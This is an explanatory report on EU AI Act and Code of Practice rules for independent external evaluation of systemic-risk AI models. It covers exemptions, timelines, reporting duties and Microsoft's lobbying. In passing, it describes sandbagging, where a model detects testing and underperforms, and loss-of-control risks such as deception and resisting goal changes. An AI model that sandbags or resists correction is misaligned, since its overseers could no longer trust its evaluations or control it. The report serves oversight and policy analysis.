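# Independent external evaluation of systemic-risk AI models under EU rules

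## What is a systemic-risk model, and what does an outside evaluator do?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places extra duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. One duty is to evaluate each of these models for dangers that could spread across society, such as help with making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary rulebook by Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts, sets out how a company can meet this duty. A company that signs the Code promises to evaluate the model itself and, unless one of two exemptions applies, to have qualified outsiders evaluate it too. These external evaluators are people or organisations, independent of the company, that test what a model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can make it do.

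### Which models the rules cover

The Act's rules on models apply to "providers", the companies or other bodies that develop a model and place it on the EU market. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. Because no list of tasks could settle every borderline case, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a measurable rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers) and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. This rule can wrongly include or exclude a model. For example, a model that only transcribes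 speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times that much computation.

Systemic-risk models are a much smaller class within general-purpose AI models. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. Measuring all this directly is hard, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion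 tokens. The total includes later fine-tuning and the computation a provider uses to generate private synthetic training data, including samples it discards.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notice is often due before training begins, because providers plan their computing needs in advance and can tell that the model will cross the threshold. A provider may argue in the notice that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards to make this argument, because in the Commission's view a model with strong safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because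 the definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" will rise as the field advances.

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model from the start of the main training run onwards as part of that single model's lifecycle. One "model" in the legal sense may therefore exist in dozens of versions with different tools and safeguards, and an evaluator has to know which version it is testing.

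### The four specified systemic risks

Every signatory must assess four risks for every systemic-risk model. Samwald and colleagues define them as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model could enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making them much easier for a malicious actor to design or acquire.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.
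- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for example by automating the discovery of software flaws and the writing of code that exploits them.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, especially over long conversations in which people do not notice the influence.

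Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond this list, such as risks to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, and analyse any they find. Evaluating the four listed risks takes quite different skills. A specialist in breaking into computer networks, for example, has no special expertise in judging whether a model's advice on culturing a pathogen would work.

### What signing the Code means, and who has signed

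The Code, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security Chapter, which contains the requirement for outside evaluation, concerns only providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

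Samwald and colleagues write in their opening objectives that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory that follows every measure could in principle still be in breach of the Act. Formal European standards will carry more weight once they exist, because a provider that meets them gains a legal presumption of conformity. Until then, the advantages of signing are practical. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, and the Commission may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance another way.

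In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed Elon Musk's xAI separately because xAI had signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI said that part of the Act and the Code promotes AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused to sign at all, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and was still not listed in September 2026.

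The public list has 21 signatures, but the number of signatories that have to find an external evaluator is almost certainly well below that. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies with no systemic-risk model may still sign the Safety and Security Chapter, and the list does not break signatures down by chapter. Several signatories are small developers, and the Commission describes the chapter as relevant to a "small number" of providers. The total has also changed since Euronews, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), counted 26 companies among the first to sign.

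### When the rules apply

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026, but the Commission's timeline after the amendment keeps the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

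The European Commission says the Act applies from 2 August 2027 to models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025. Under the single-model convention, this later date also covers updates to those models. If a provider fine-tunes a model from early 2025 and releases the result in 2026, the Commission regards both as the same model.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a provider is preparing to release a new model and has appointed an outside firm to test it for cyber offence. The steps in this example follow the standards that Samwald and colleagues set for model evaluations.

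The work begins with scoping. By this stage the provider should have written risk scenarios, such as one in which a small criminal group uses the model to break into hospital networks. It should also have defined measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The evaluator and the provider decide which scenario to test and what result would suggest that the model has entered the next tier. Then they choose methods. A question-and-answer test is cheap but measures only knowledge. In a task-based evaluation, the model does the work itself, such as attacking a practice network. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. It comes closest to measuring the actual risk, but it costs the most.

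The firm then needs access to the model. An ordinary customer account would be of limited use, because a released model refuses many dangerous requests, and evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model was capable of doing what was asked. The firm therefore asks for a helpful-only version, which has few or no safety restrictions. It may also need the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the results of earlier tests. It needs the version with safeguards too, because the provider may be relying on those safeguards to call the risk acceptable, and someone has to try to break them.

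The firm then turns to elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. A model that fails a hacking task from a single plain prompt may succeed with a command line, standard tools, better instructions and fifty attempts. The evaluators can also fine-tune it for the task. Under the Code, elicitation must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could manage, and it must reflect the tools that real products will give the model. It must also reduce the chance of sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability. Weak elicitation is a serious flaw because it understates the model's abilities and so makes a dangerous model look safe.

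The firm repeats each task many times under varied conditions. Its engineers read the records of what the model did, looking for software bugs and stray refusals that would lower the score for reasons unrelated to ability. The tests should also include some open-ended exploration, since a fixed set of tasks can reveal only the behaviour that its designers thought of. The provider may not store or analyse the firm's inputs and outputs without the firm's permission.

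The firm analyses the scores to judge the risk, but results from a small number of tasks can be badly misleading. If the model solves none of 20 tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, even if the tasks are a fair random sample of the kind that matters. A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can try many targets. The firm also has to consider how closely its practice network resembles a defended one, and how well skilled humans do on the same tasks.

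Finally, the provider must attach any available report from the firm to its Model Report, the document on the model's risks and safeguards that it gives the AI Office, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The provider does not have to agree with the firm's report. The Code also gives the evaluators no veto over the model's release. The provider makes that decision, but it must explain to the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' input informed it.

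### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

Outsiders may examine a systemic-risk model or its provider under four provisions. These are easy to confuse, partly because two are numbered 3.5.

| Kind of scrutiny | Provision | What the outsiders examine | Who selects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Appendix 3.5 of the Code | The model's capabilities and behaviour, for a given systemic risk | The provider |
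| Testing after release | Measure 3.5 of the Code | The most capable released version, and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards | The provider, under criteria that it publishes |
| Security review | Appendix 4.5 of the Code | The provider's defences against theft and sabotage | The provider |
| AI Office evaluation | Article 92 of the Act | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risks at EU level | The Commission |

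The evaluation in the hospital example falls under Appendix 3.5 and is part of the full risk assessment that a signatory completes before placing a model on the market. The signatory must repeat the full assessment if something later undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a material gain in capability.

Measure 3.5 covers monitoring of a model already in use. Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model so that they may find problems missed before release. These evaluators apply for access and need not work to the provider's release schedule. Their findings can lead the provider to revise its Model Report, but they come too late to inform the original release decision.

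A security review under Appendix 4.5 examines whether an intruder or a disloyal employee could steal the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. The threats that a signatory must plan for include a team roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros to spend. The review does not assess what the model can do, so a provider could pass with a model that readily explains how to make nerve agents. The Code calls for independent outside security reviews where the provider's internal expertise is inadequate.

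All three of these depend on a provider's decision to sign. *Article 92*, published by the European Commission, binds every provider of a general-purpose model, including Meta. After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself when the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and a provider that denies access faces a fine.

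Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This can include, but is not limited to, every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission's testers are doing. When it appoints experts, it must look at any contracts they have held with this or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

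## When must a provider bring in outside evaluators?

Article 92 does not oblige the Commission to evaluate any particular model, so routine outside testing depends on Appendix 3.5 of the Code. There, Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Papadatos describes this as a response to long-standing concerns about companies "grading their own homework on safety".

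The outside evaluation comes in addition to the provider's own, so a provider needs both even if it has a large internal testing team or hires an excellent outside firm. Both evaluations must meet the Code's standards for rigour and elicitation.

### Two exemptions, applied risk by risk

The requirement applies separately to each systemic risk that the provider has identified. It falls away in only two cases:

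- The model is a similarly safe or safer model, which means that it passes a comparison with a safe reference model for the risk in question.
- The provider searched early for qualified evaluators, promptly notified those it identified, and still failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

A tight launch date, a small budget or a fear of leaks does not excuse a provider from using outsiders.

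Suppose a new model writes working cyber-attack code far more often than its predecessor but is no more capable in biology, chemistry or persuasion. If it passes the comparison test for every other risk, the provider needs outside evaluators only for cyber offence. If it also fails the test for harmful manipulation, the provider needs outside evaluators for that risk too, however thorough the cyber evaluation is. The same rule applies to any further systemic risk the provider identifies.

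Appendix 3.5 sets no minimum number of evaluators. The reporting rules refer to "at least one", so a single firm with expertise in several risks could apparently cover them all.

The European Commission said that until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Office would not treat a signatory as having broken its commitments merely because it had not yet implemented all of them.

### The full risk assessment as the trigger

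Under the Code, a provider needs outside evaluators whenever it must carry out a "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Appendix 3 governs the evaluations in that process, and the Code sets no separate timetable for outside evaluation. The provider first identifies the systemic risks and analyses each one, partly through model evaluations. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must complete the process at least once before placing the model on the market.

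Measure 7.6 sets out what can undermine the provider's case and so require it to repeat the process. Samwald and colleagues count a material change in capability whether it comes from further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. A serious incident counts, and so does a near miss (an event that could have become a serious incident), even if it involved only a similar model from another company. The provider may also have to repeat the process if customers start building the model into different kinds of product, or if researchers develop a much better test or show that the tests used before release were misleading.

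The deadline for a new assessment depends on what triggers it. When a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new assessment, it must finish the assessment before the changed version goes on the market. For other triggers, such as an incident, the provider only has to update its Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time". The model can stay available in the meantime unless the provider concludes that the risks are no longer acceptable. The provider must then restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

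A provider must also update the Model Report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on a new full assessment. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if it will have a more capable model on the market within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

A repeat assessment does not always require a full new round of outside testing, because the provider may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Suppose a provider lets its chatbot run code and browse the web unattended. An earlier outside evaluation of cyber offence would be weak evidence about the new version. An evaluation of whether the model can talk a novice through culturing a pathogen might still hold, although web access could weaken that conclusion. The provider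 makes this judgement, and the AI Office can check it when it receives the updated report, which is due within five business days of the provider's final internal approval. A provider could therefore rely on an outdated outside evaluation for some time before the AI Office questioned it.

### Lighter tests during development

While a model is in development, signatories run simpler checks, often automated, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in advance. A trigger point might be reaching a certain amount of training computation or giving more staff access. These checks do not have to follow Appendix 3, so they do not require an outside evaluator.

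*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what such a schedule could look like. Its imaginary developer tests the model after each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) and after each phase of later training. It also tests before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or relying on it for significant internal operations. If effective compute grew a hundredfold over a training run, the doubling rule alone would produce six rounds of tests, all internal. METR offers the document as a starting point for companies and does not claim that it complies fully with the Code.

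The lighter tests can still lead to outside evaluation. If one gives a worrying result, the provider must widen or deepen its assessment, or carry out the full process early. Under the Code, the provider decides which response fits the result.

### Models used only inside the company

A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Companies can use such models to help design their successors, and Papadatos considers internally used models a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

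The rules are fairly clear for a model that the provider intends to release. The provider must assess and mitigate risks even during development. Outside evaluators must have finished their work by the time the model reaches the market, but not necessarily before the provider's own staff start using it. The provider must judge the risks of that internal use acceptable, but it can rely on the lighter tests to do so.

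The law is less clear about models that a company never releases. Papadatos thinks the Code doesn't cover them because the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. The Act's wording supports this view. Pistillo explains that the Act covers AI systems that a company puts "into service", including for its own use in the EU, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

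The opposing argument starts from recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Under this recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. A model used for work inside a company is normally part of a larger system that includes software tools and permission to use them. On Pistillo's reading, much ordinary internal use would therefore count as placing the model on the market. The recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but its next sentence adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

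The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets these sentences together to mean that the exclusion for internal processes does not apply to systemic-risk models. The Commission's later FAQ does not repeat this point. It counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

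A company could also invoke the Act's exemption for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law based on the scale and purpose of the work. Training a small model to study how deception arises would probably qualify, while using a frontier model to improve the company's training methods probably would not. He accepts that the boundary is blurred, since a basic discovery may end up in the next product.

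The case for covering internal models is strongest where staff in the EU use a model across the business. It is weaker where an American company runs a model only in the United States to help its own researchers, because the Act defines putting a system into service by reference to use "in the Union". Even the stronger argument relies on a recital, which can help to interpret an article of the Act but cannot override it. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. Until it does, a company that uses its best model only internally has a serious argument that it needs no outside evaluator.

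### What the provider must report

The Model Report must tell the AI Office how the outside evaluation came about and what the provider did with it.

| Measure | What the Model Report must include |
|---|---|
| 7.2 | Whether and how the outside evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed |
| 7.3 | The access and other resources that the evaluators received |
| 7.4, if at least one evaluator took part | Any available reports from the evaluators, and an explanation of why the provider chose them, based on the qualification criteria |
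| 7.4, if no evaluator took part | A justification showing that one of the two exemptions applied |

The evaluators can tell the AI Office themselves what access they had, at the same time as the provider submits its report. This is useful if the two sides disagree about whether the access was good enough. The rule on evaluators' reports is looser, since it covers only reports that are "available" and leaves the evaluators in control of publication. Appendix 3.5 does not require evaluators to write a report, so if a firm gave its findings only in a meeting, there might be no report to attach.

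The justification requirement has another gap when a provider uses outside evaluators for only some risks. Suppose a provider finds a cyber evaluator but nobody qualified to test harmful manipulation. Read literally, Measure 7.4 requires a justification only if no outside evaluator took part, so it would not require the provider to explain the missing manipulation evaluation. This can hardly be the intention, since the requirement for outside evaluation applies risk by risk. Samwald and colleagues also ask signatories to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and on that basis a provider should justify each missing evaluation.

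Measure 7.3 also calls for all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. For outside tests, the provider needs the evaluators' permission to keep these records, and would presumably have to ask for it when signing the contract.

The public will see less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment in general terms, but the Code does not require it to name the evaluators or report their findings.

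### What happens after an unfavourable finding

Suppose an outside firm concludes that a model has entered the next risk tier for cyber offence, and the provider disagrees because it thinks the firm's practice network was too easy to attack. The firm has no veto, but the provider must take the firm's results into account in its risk analysis and include a safety margin for possible errors in the assessment. If the provider then accepts that the risk is too high, it may not release the model until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risk. If it goes ahead, it must send the AI Office a detailed justification.

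A provider need not decide in advance how much weight to give an outside evaluation, so it can choose after seeing the findings. Its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk, must explain how input from governments and other outside parties influences decisions to proceed, but Samwald and colleagues expressly exclude external evaluations from this requirement. The AI Office may therefore learn how a provider uses evaluators' findings only from the Model Report, after the provider has made its decision.

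### Help for smaller providers

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps, must meet the same requirement. They may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources" to help them with outside evaluation, but the Code does not commit it to paying for an evaluator. They may also put less detail in their Model Reports if they lack the staff.

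### A calendar for one model

The example below assumes a provider that has just finished training a model, has no evaluator lined up and needs one for a single risk. Two of the durations are examples from Samwald and colleagues: a public call lasting 20 business days, and an evaluation of at least 20 business days, which they consider appropriate for most risks and methods. The other durations are fairly optimistic assumptions.

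| Business days | Step | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Public call for evaluators | Example in the Code |
| 21–25 | Selection, contract and setting up access | Assumption |
| 26–45 | Outside evaluation | Example in the Code |
| 46–50 | Analysis of the results and decision on release | Assumption |
| 51–55 | Completion of the Model Report | Assumption |

The provider can release the model at the end of day 55, eleven weeks after starting the process. If it needs evaluators for several risks, the total time stays the same as long as they work in parallel.

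The Code allows a provider to deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith. In this example, the extension lets the provider release the model only five days earlier, at the end of day 50, and send the full report by day 65. The provider must still submit an interim report without delay, explaining why the risks are acceptable and how the evaluators' input informed its decision. It can't write that explanation until the evaluation is over, so outsiders have to test the model before its release.

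Starting the search early saves much more time. The provider usually knows before training begins that the model will cross the compute threshold, so it could run the public call and sign a contract during training. The time from finished model to release would then fall to 30 business days, or 25 with a late Model Report. A provider that already works with a qualified firm may not need a public call at all, since the Code mentions the call only as one way to search.

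If the evaluators break the model's safeguards at the end of their 20 days, the provider may need ten business days for repairs and another ten for a limited retest, which would extend the schedule from eleven weeks to fifteen.

Some providers now release models faster than this. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The gap was 15 weekdays, shorter than the 20-day evaluation alone. This doesn't show that anyone rushed the testing, because a company can have one model evaluated while it prepares another. But a provider that kept up this pace and allowed 30 business days between finishing and releasing each model would always have two models in the process at once. It would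 need standing agreements with evaluators, since it would have no time to run a new public call for each release.

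## Does the AI Act itself require outside evaluation?

Unlike Appendix 3.5, which binds only providers that sign the Code, the AI Act binds every provider. None of its articles expressly requires outsiders to evaluate a systemic-risk model before release. However, the Act does require an evaluation good enough to find the risks, and a company may not always be able to do that alone. On the most defensible reading, the Act imposes no general duty to use outsiders, but the Commission could find a particular assessment inadequate because the provider lacked expertise that only outsiders could have supplied.

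### The wording of the Act

Article 55(1) sets out the two relevant duties (quoted here from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). Point (a) requires a provider to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Point (b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. Neither point specifies who should do this work.

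The preamble does mention outside testers. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should conduct adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Annex XI, which lists the technical documents a provider must keep, is binding, unlike a recital. Section 2 of the annex, as quoted in CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to describe, "where applicable", their measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing".

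Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a European standard exists. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage the drafting of these codes, which must cover the duties in Article 55.

### The case that providers may choose

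Microsoft has made the fullest legal argument that the Act lets providers choose between internal and external evaluation. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper from April 2025, argues that the Act requires evaluation but "does not mandate a specific method", and that recital 114 explicitly allows providers to test internally or externally. The paper is unsigned, but Microsoft Deutschland GmbH's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2025), lists it among the statements the company sent to the federal economy ministry.

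The rest of the Act gives this argument some support. For certain high-risk AI systems, including some used for biometric identification, the Act can require an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation approved by national authorities to do this work. The legislators knew how to write such a requirement but did not write one for general-purpose models. Article 92 also distinguishes between independent and internal work. The European Commission may appoint "independent experts" when it evaluates a model, and the AI Office may question the provider about its "internal testing" before requesting access. Article 55 has no comparable wording about independence.

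Annex XI supports Microsoft's position more than the recital does, because the annex is binding. If every provider had to use external testers, the legislators would have had little reason to write "and/or". However, the annex only lists documents, and it covers adversarial testing rather than every kind of model evaluation. It shows that the legislators expected some providers to test internally, but not that internal testing is always good enough.

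The Act's drafting history also suggests that developers may choose between internal and external evaluation, though less clearly than industry has claimed. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 and reached an informal agreement with the Council on 9 December (European Sources Online). In the June text, Parliament wanted developers of "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models, to assess them by appropriate methods, such as model evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts". The negotiators left that phrase out of the final Article 55 and instead mentioned internal and external testing together in the recital and the annex.

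CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, goes further in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), saying that the legislators "explicitly rejected" mandatory third-party assessment during the negotiations. Parliament's text does not support this, because it mentioned independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, so it contained no mandate to reject. Negotiators may have turned down a stricter proposal in private, but CCIA Europe cites none. The removal of the phrase about independent experts is still some evidence that negotiators did not want to commit providers to using outside evaluators.

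### The case that the Act can require outsiders

Recital 114 gives only weak support for an unlimited right to choose between internal and external testing, because a recital cannot override an article. If Article 55 required outside help in a given case, a provider could not rely on the recital to avoid getting it.

The words "as appropriate" could also be read in two ways. They may let a provider choose whichever kind of testing it prefers, or they may require it to use the kind that suits the model and the risk. Under the second reading, the Commission can review the provider's choice and reject a bad one. This reading fits the duty's purpose better, because the duty exists to find dangers and a method that is bound to miss them is hardly appropriate.

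The phrase "state of the art" could be a basis for requiring outside evaluation. If leading developers routinely let outsiders test their models, a company that uses only its own staff may no longer meet that standard. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, another paper from its German lobbying file, Microsoft acknowledged "still-evolving norms" under which developers give selected assessors access before or after release.

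In Article 55(1)(a), "state of the art" describes protocols and tools, which a company's own employees can use as well as anyone else. A provider could satisfy the wording by running the best available biology test itself, exactly as the test's designers intended. The argument that the phrase requires outside evaluation would be much stronger if a recognised protocol made independence part of the method, for example by requiring someone other than the provider to keep the questions secret and mark the answers.

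The purpose of the duty provides a better argument, at least for some risks. Suppose a provider wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Much of the knowledge needed to judge the model's answers is classified, and none of the provider's staff has a security clearance, so they may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Unless the provider finds someone who can, it has not assessed the risk as Article 55(1)(b) requires. In that case, the Act would in practice require outside help.

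The argument from the Act's purpose is strongest where a provider lacks particular knowledge, skill or access to information. A provider's commercial interest in a favourable result is a good reason to want outside evaluators, but it is a weaker basis for a legal duty because every provider has that interest. If it alone made internal testing inadequate, no provider could rely on internal testing, and the choice in recital 114 between internal and external testing would have no purpose.

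In October 2026, the AI Office called the involvement of external evaluators "a key element for assessing and mitigating the systemic risks" of these models, "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b) and specified in the Code. The statement appears in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a page introducing a workshop report. The phrase "as set out in" more naturally refers to assessing and mitigating risks than to involving external evaluators, because Article 55(1)(b) mentions only risk assessment and mitigation. A "key element" is also less than a legal requirement, and the AI Office's opinion does not bind the courts.

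Still, the reference to point (b) could matter in a dispute. Recital 114 mentions the choice between internal and external testing in its sentence on model evaluations, which corresponds to point (a). The next sentence, on continuously assessing and mitigating systemic risks, corresponds to point (b) and does not mention that choice. The AI Office could therefore argue that outside evaluators are a means of assessing risk under point (b), even if a provider may do all its adversarial testing internally under point (a).

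That argument has its own weakness, because the second sentence doesn't list outside evaluation among its examples of suitable measures. The examples include risk-management policies, monitoring after release and cooperation along the AI value chain (the companies that supply, build on or use a model).

Microsoft is therefore right that the Act contains no general requirement for outside evaluation, but wrong if it means that the Commission must accept whatever a provider chooses. A provider with experienced biologists, good tests and a record of finding problems could plausibly assess biological risk alone, but it could not do so if its staff were unable to judge the model's answers. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so the Court of Justice has had little opportunity to rule on when a provider's own assessment is enough.

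### How the Code's wording changed

The independent experts who drafted the Code had to turn these open-ended duties into instructions. Soon after the Act's adoption, researchers at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, had already proposed that independent third parties test systemic-risk models so that the results would be reliable and standardised.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) already included outside evaluation. Measure 17 committed signatories to "enable" independent experts to assess a model's risks and safeguards throughout its life "as appropriate", especially at high levels of severity. Sub-Measure 17.1 was firmer, committing them to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or third-party evaluators. The working group chairs cited Article 55(1) and recital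 114 of the AI Act as the legal basis.

The chairs had not yet decided how the measure would work. They asked readers when outside assessment before release would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and how it should vary with the severity of the risk. They also asked who counted as an appropriate evaluator, given "the current immaturity of the industry", and whether the AI Office could support smaller providers. The draft did not define "sufficient", so a provider could not tell whether two days' work by one consultant would be enough.

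The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* noted that the Act did not yet provide for the external audits proposed in the draft Code, and quoted recital 114 for comparison. It added that the Commission could give a code general validity across the EU, which in The Decoder's view would turn the promise of external testing into law. The final Code remained voluntary.

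The chairs restructured the Code in the second draft, published in December 2024. According to the European Commission, they also tried to make clear which obligations came from the Act. In the third draft, from March 2025, they focused on streamlining and simplifying the text, as they explained in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

By then, outside assessment had its own set of measures. According to Microsoft's comments, Measure II.11.1 covered assessment before a model reaches the market, Measure II.11.2 covered assessment afterwards, and Measure II.4.11 covered the evaluators' qualifications and access. Microsoft understood outside assessment to be mandatory and asked the chairs to make it optional.

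Samwald and colleagues kept the duty in the final text of July 2025, subject to the two exemptions. The phrase "as appropriate", which softened Measure 17 in the first draft, does not qualify the duty. The text no longer lists the AI Office as an example of a tester.

Microsoft proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only when a provider met three conditions. Two of those conditions resemble the exemptions in the final Code.

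| Microsoft's condition for encouraging outside assessment | Position in the final Code |
|---|---|
| The model poses additional risks compared with existing models | A similarly safe or safer model is exempt |
| The provider lacks sufficient internal expertise | No equivalent: a provider with excellent staff still needs outsiders |
| The provider can find qualified assessors | A provider that searches early and still fails to appoint anyone is exempt |

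This resemblance shows that the real disagreement was over internal expertise. Under Microsoft's proposal, a large developer with strong internal teams would rarely have been even encouraged to use outside evaluators. The resemblance does not show that Microsoft's paper caused the exemptions, since many other participants also commented on the drafts.

### The lobbying over outside evaluation

Besides its legal objection that the drafts went beyond the Act, Microsoft objected that they went beyond existing practice. The second draft expected providers to give external evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support and computing budget, along with "non-restrictive" access to models. In its paper on that draft, Microsoft said these terms "go far beyond" the norm, in which developers give a few assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. A company could object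 to these terms while accepting that outsiders should test its models.

Microsoft suggested that the Code recognise other kinds of outside help after release, including external research, arrangements for reporting flaws responsibly, and bug bounties (payments for finding and reporting flaws). These can reveal problems that a planned evaluation misses, but they are poor substitutes for one. A bounty hunter who finds nothing usually has no reason to write a report, so the provider learns little about how hard anyone looked or how capable the model is at a given task.

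In its April paper, Microsoft made a more practical case against a mandatory rule. It argued that the science of AI evaluation was young, that few outsiders could assess systemic risks at the model level, and that nobody had yet established good criteria for judging whether their tests were valid. A requirement would therefore, in Microsoft's view, use scarce resources without clear benefit. The shortage of evaluators is a good reason to exempt a provider that can't find one. The immaturity of the science is less persuasive as an argument for internal testing, because a provider's own evaluators have to use the same methods.

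Microsoft also warned against setting fixed qualifications for evaluators too early. It argued that, without evidence about which credentials predict good work, formal criteria could exclude capable people with unusual backgrounds. This objection is stronger than the legal one, since a skilled hacker may have no academic qualifications. But it supports making the criteria flexible rather than letting providers do without external evaluators.

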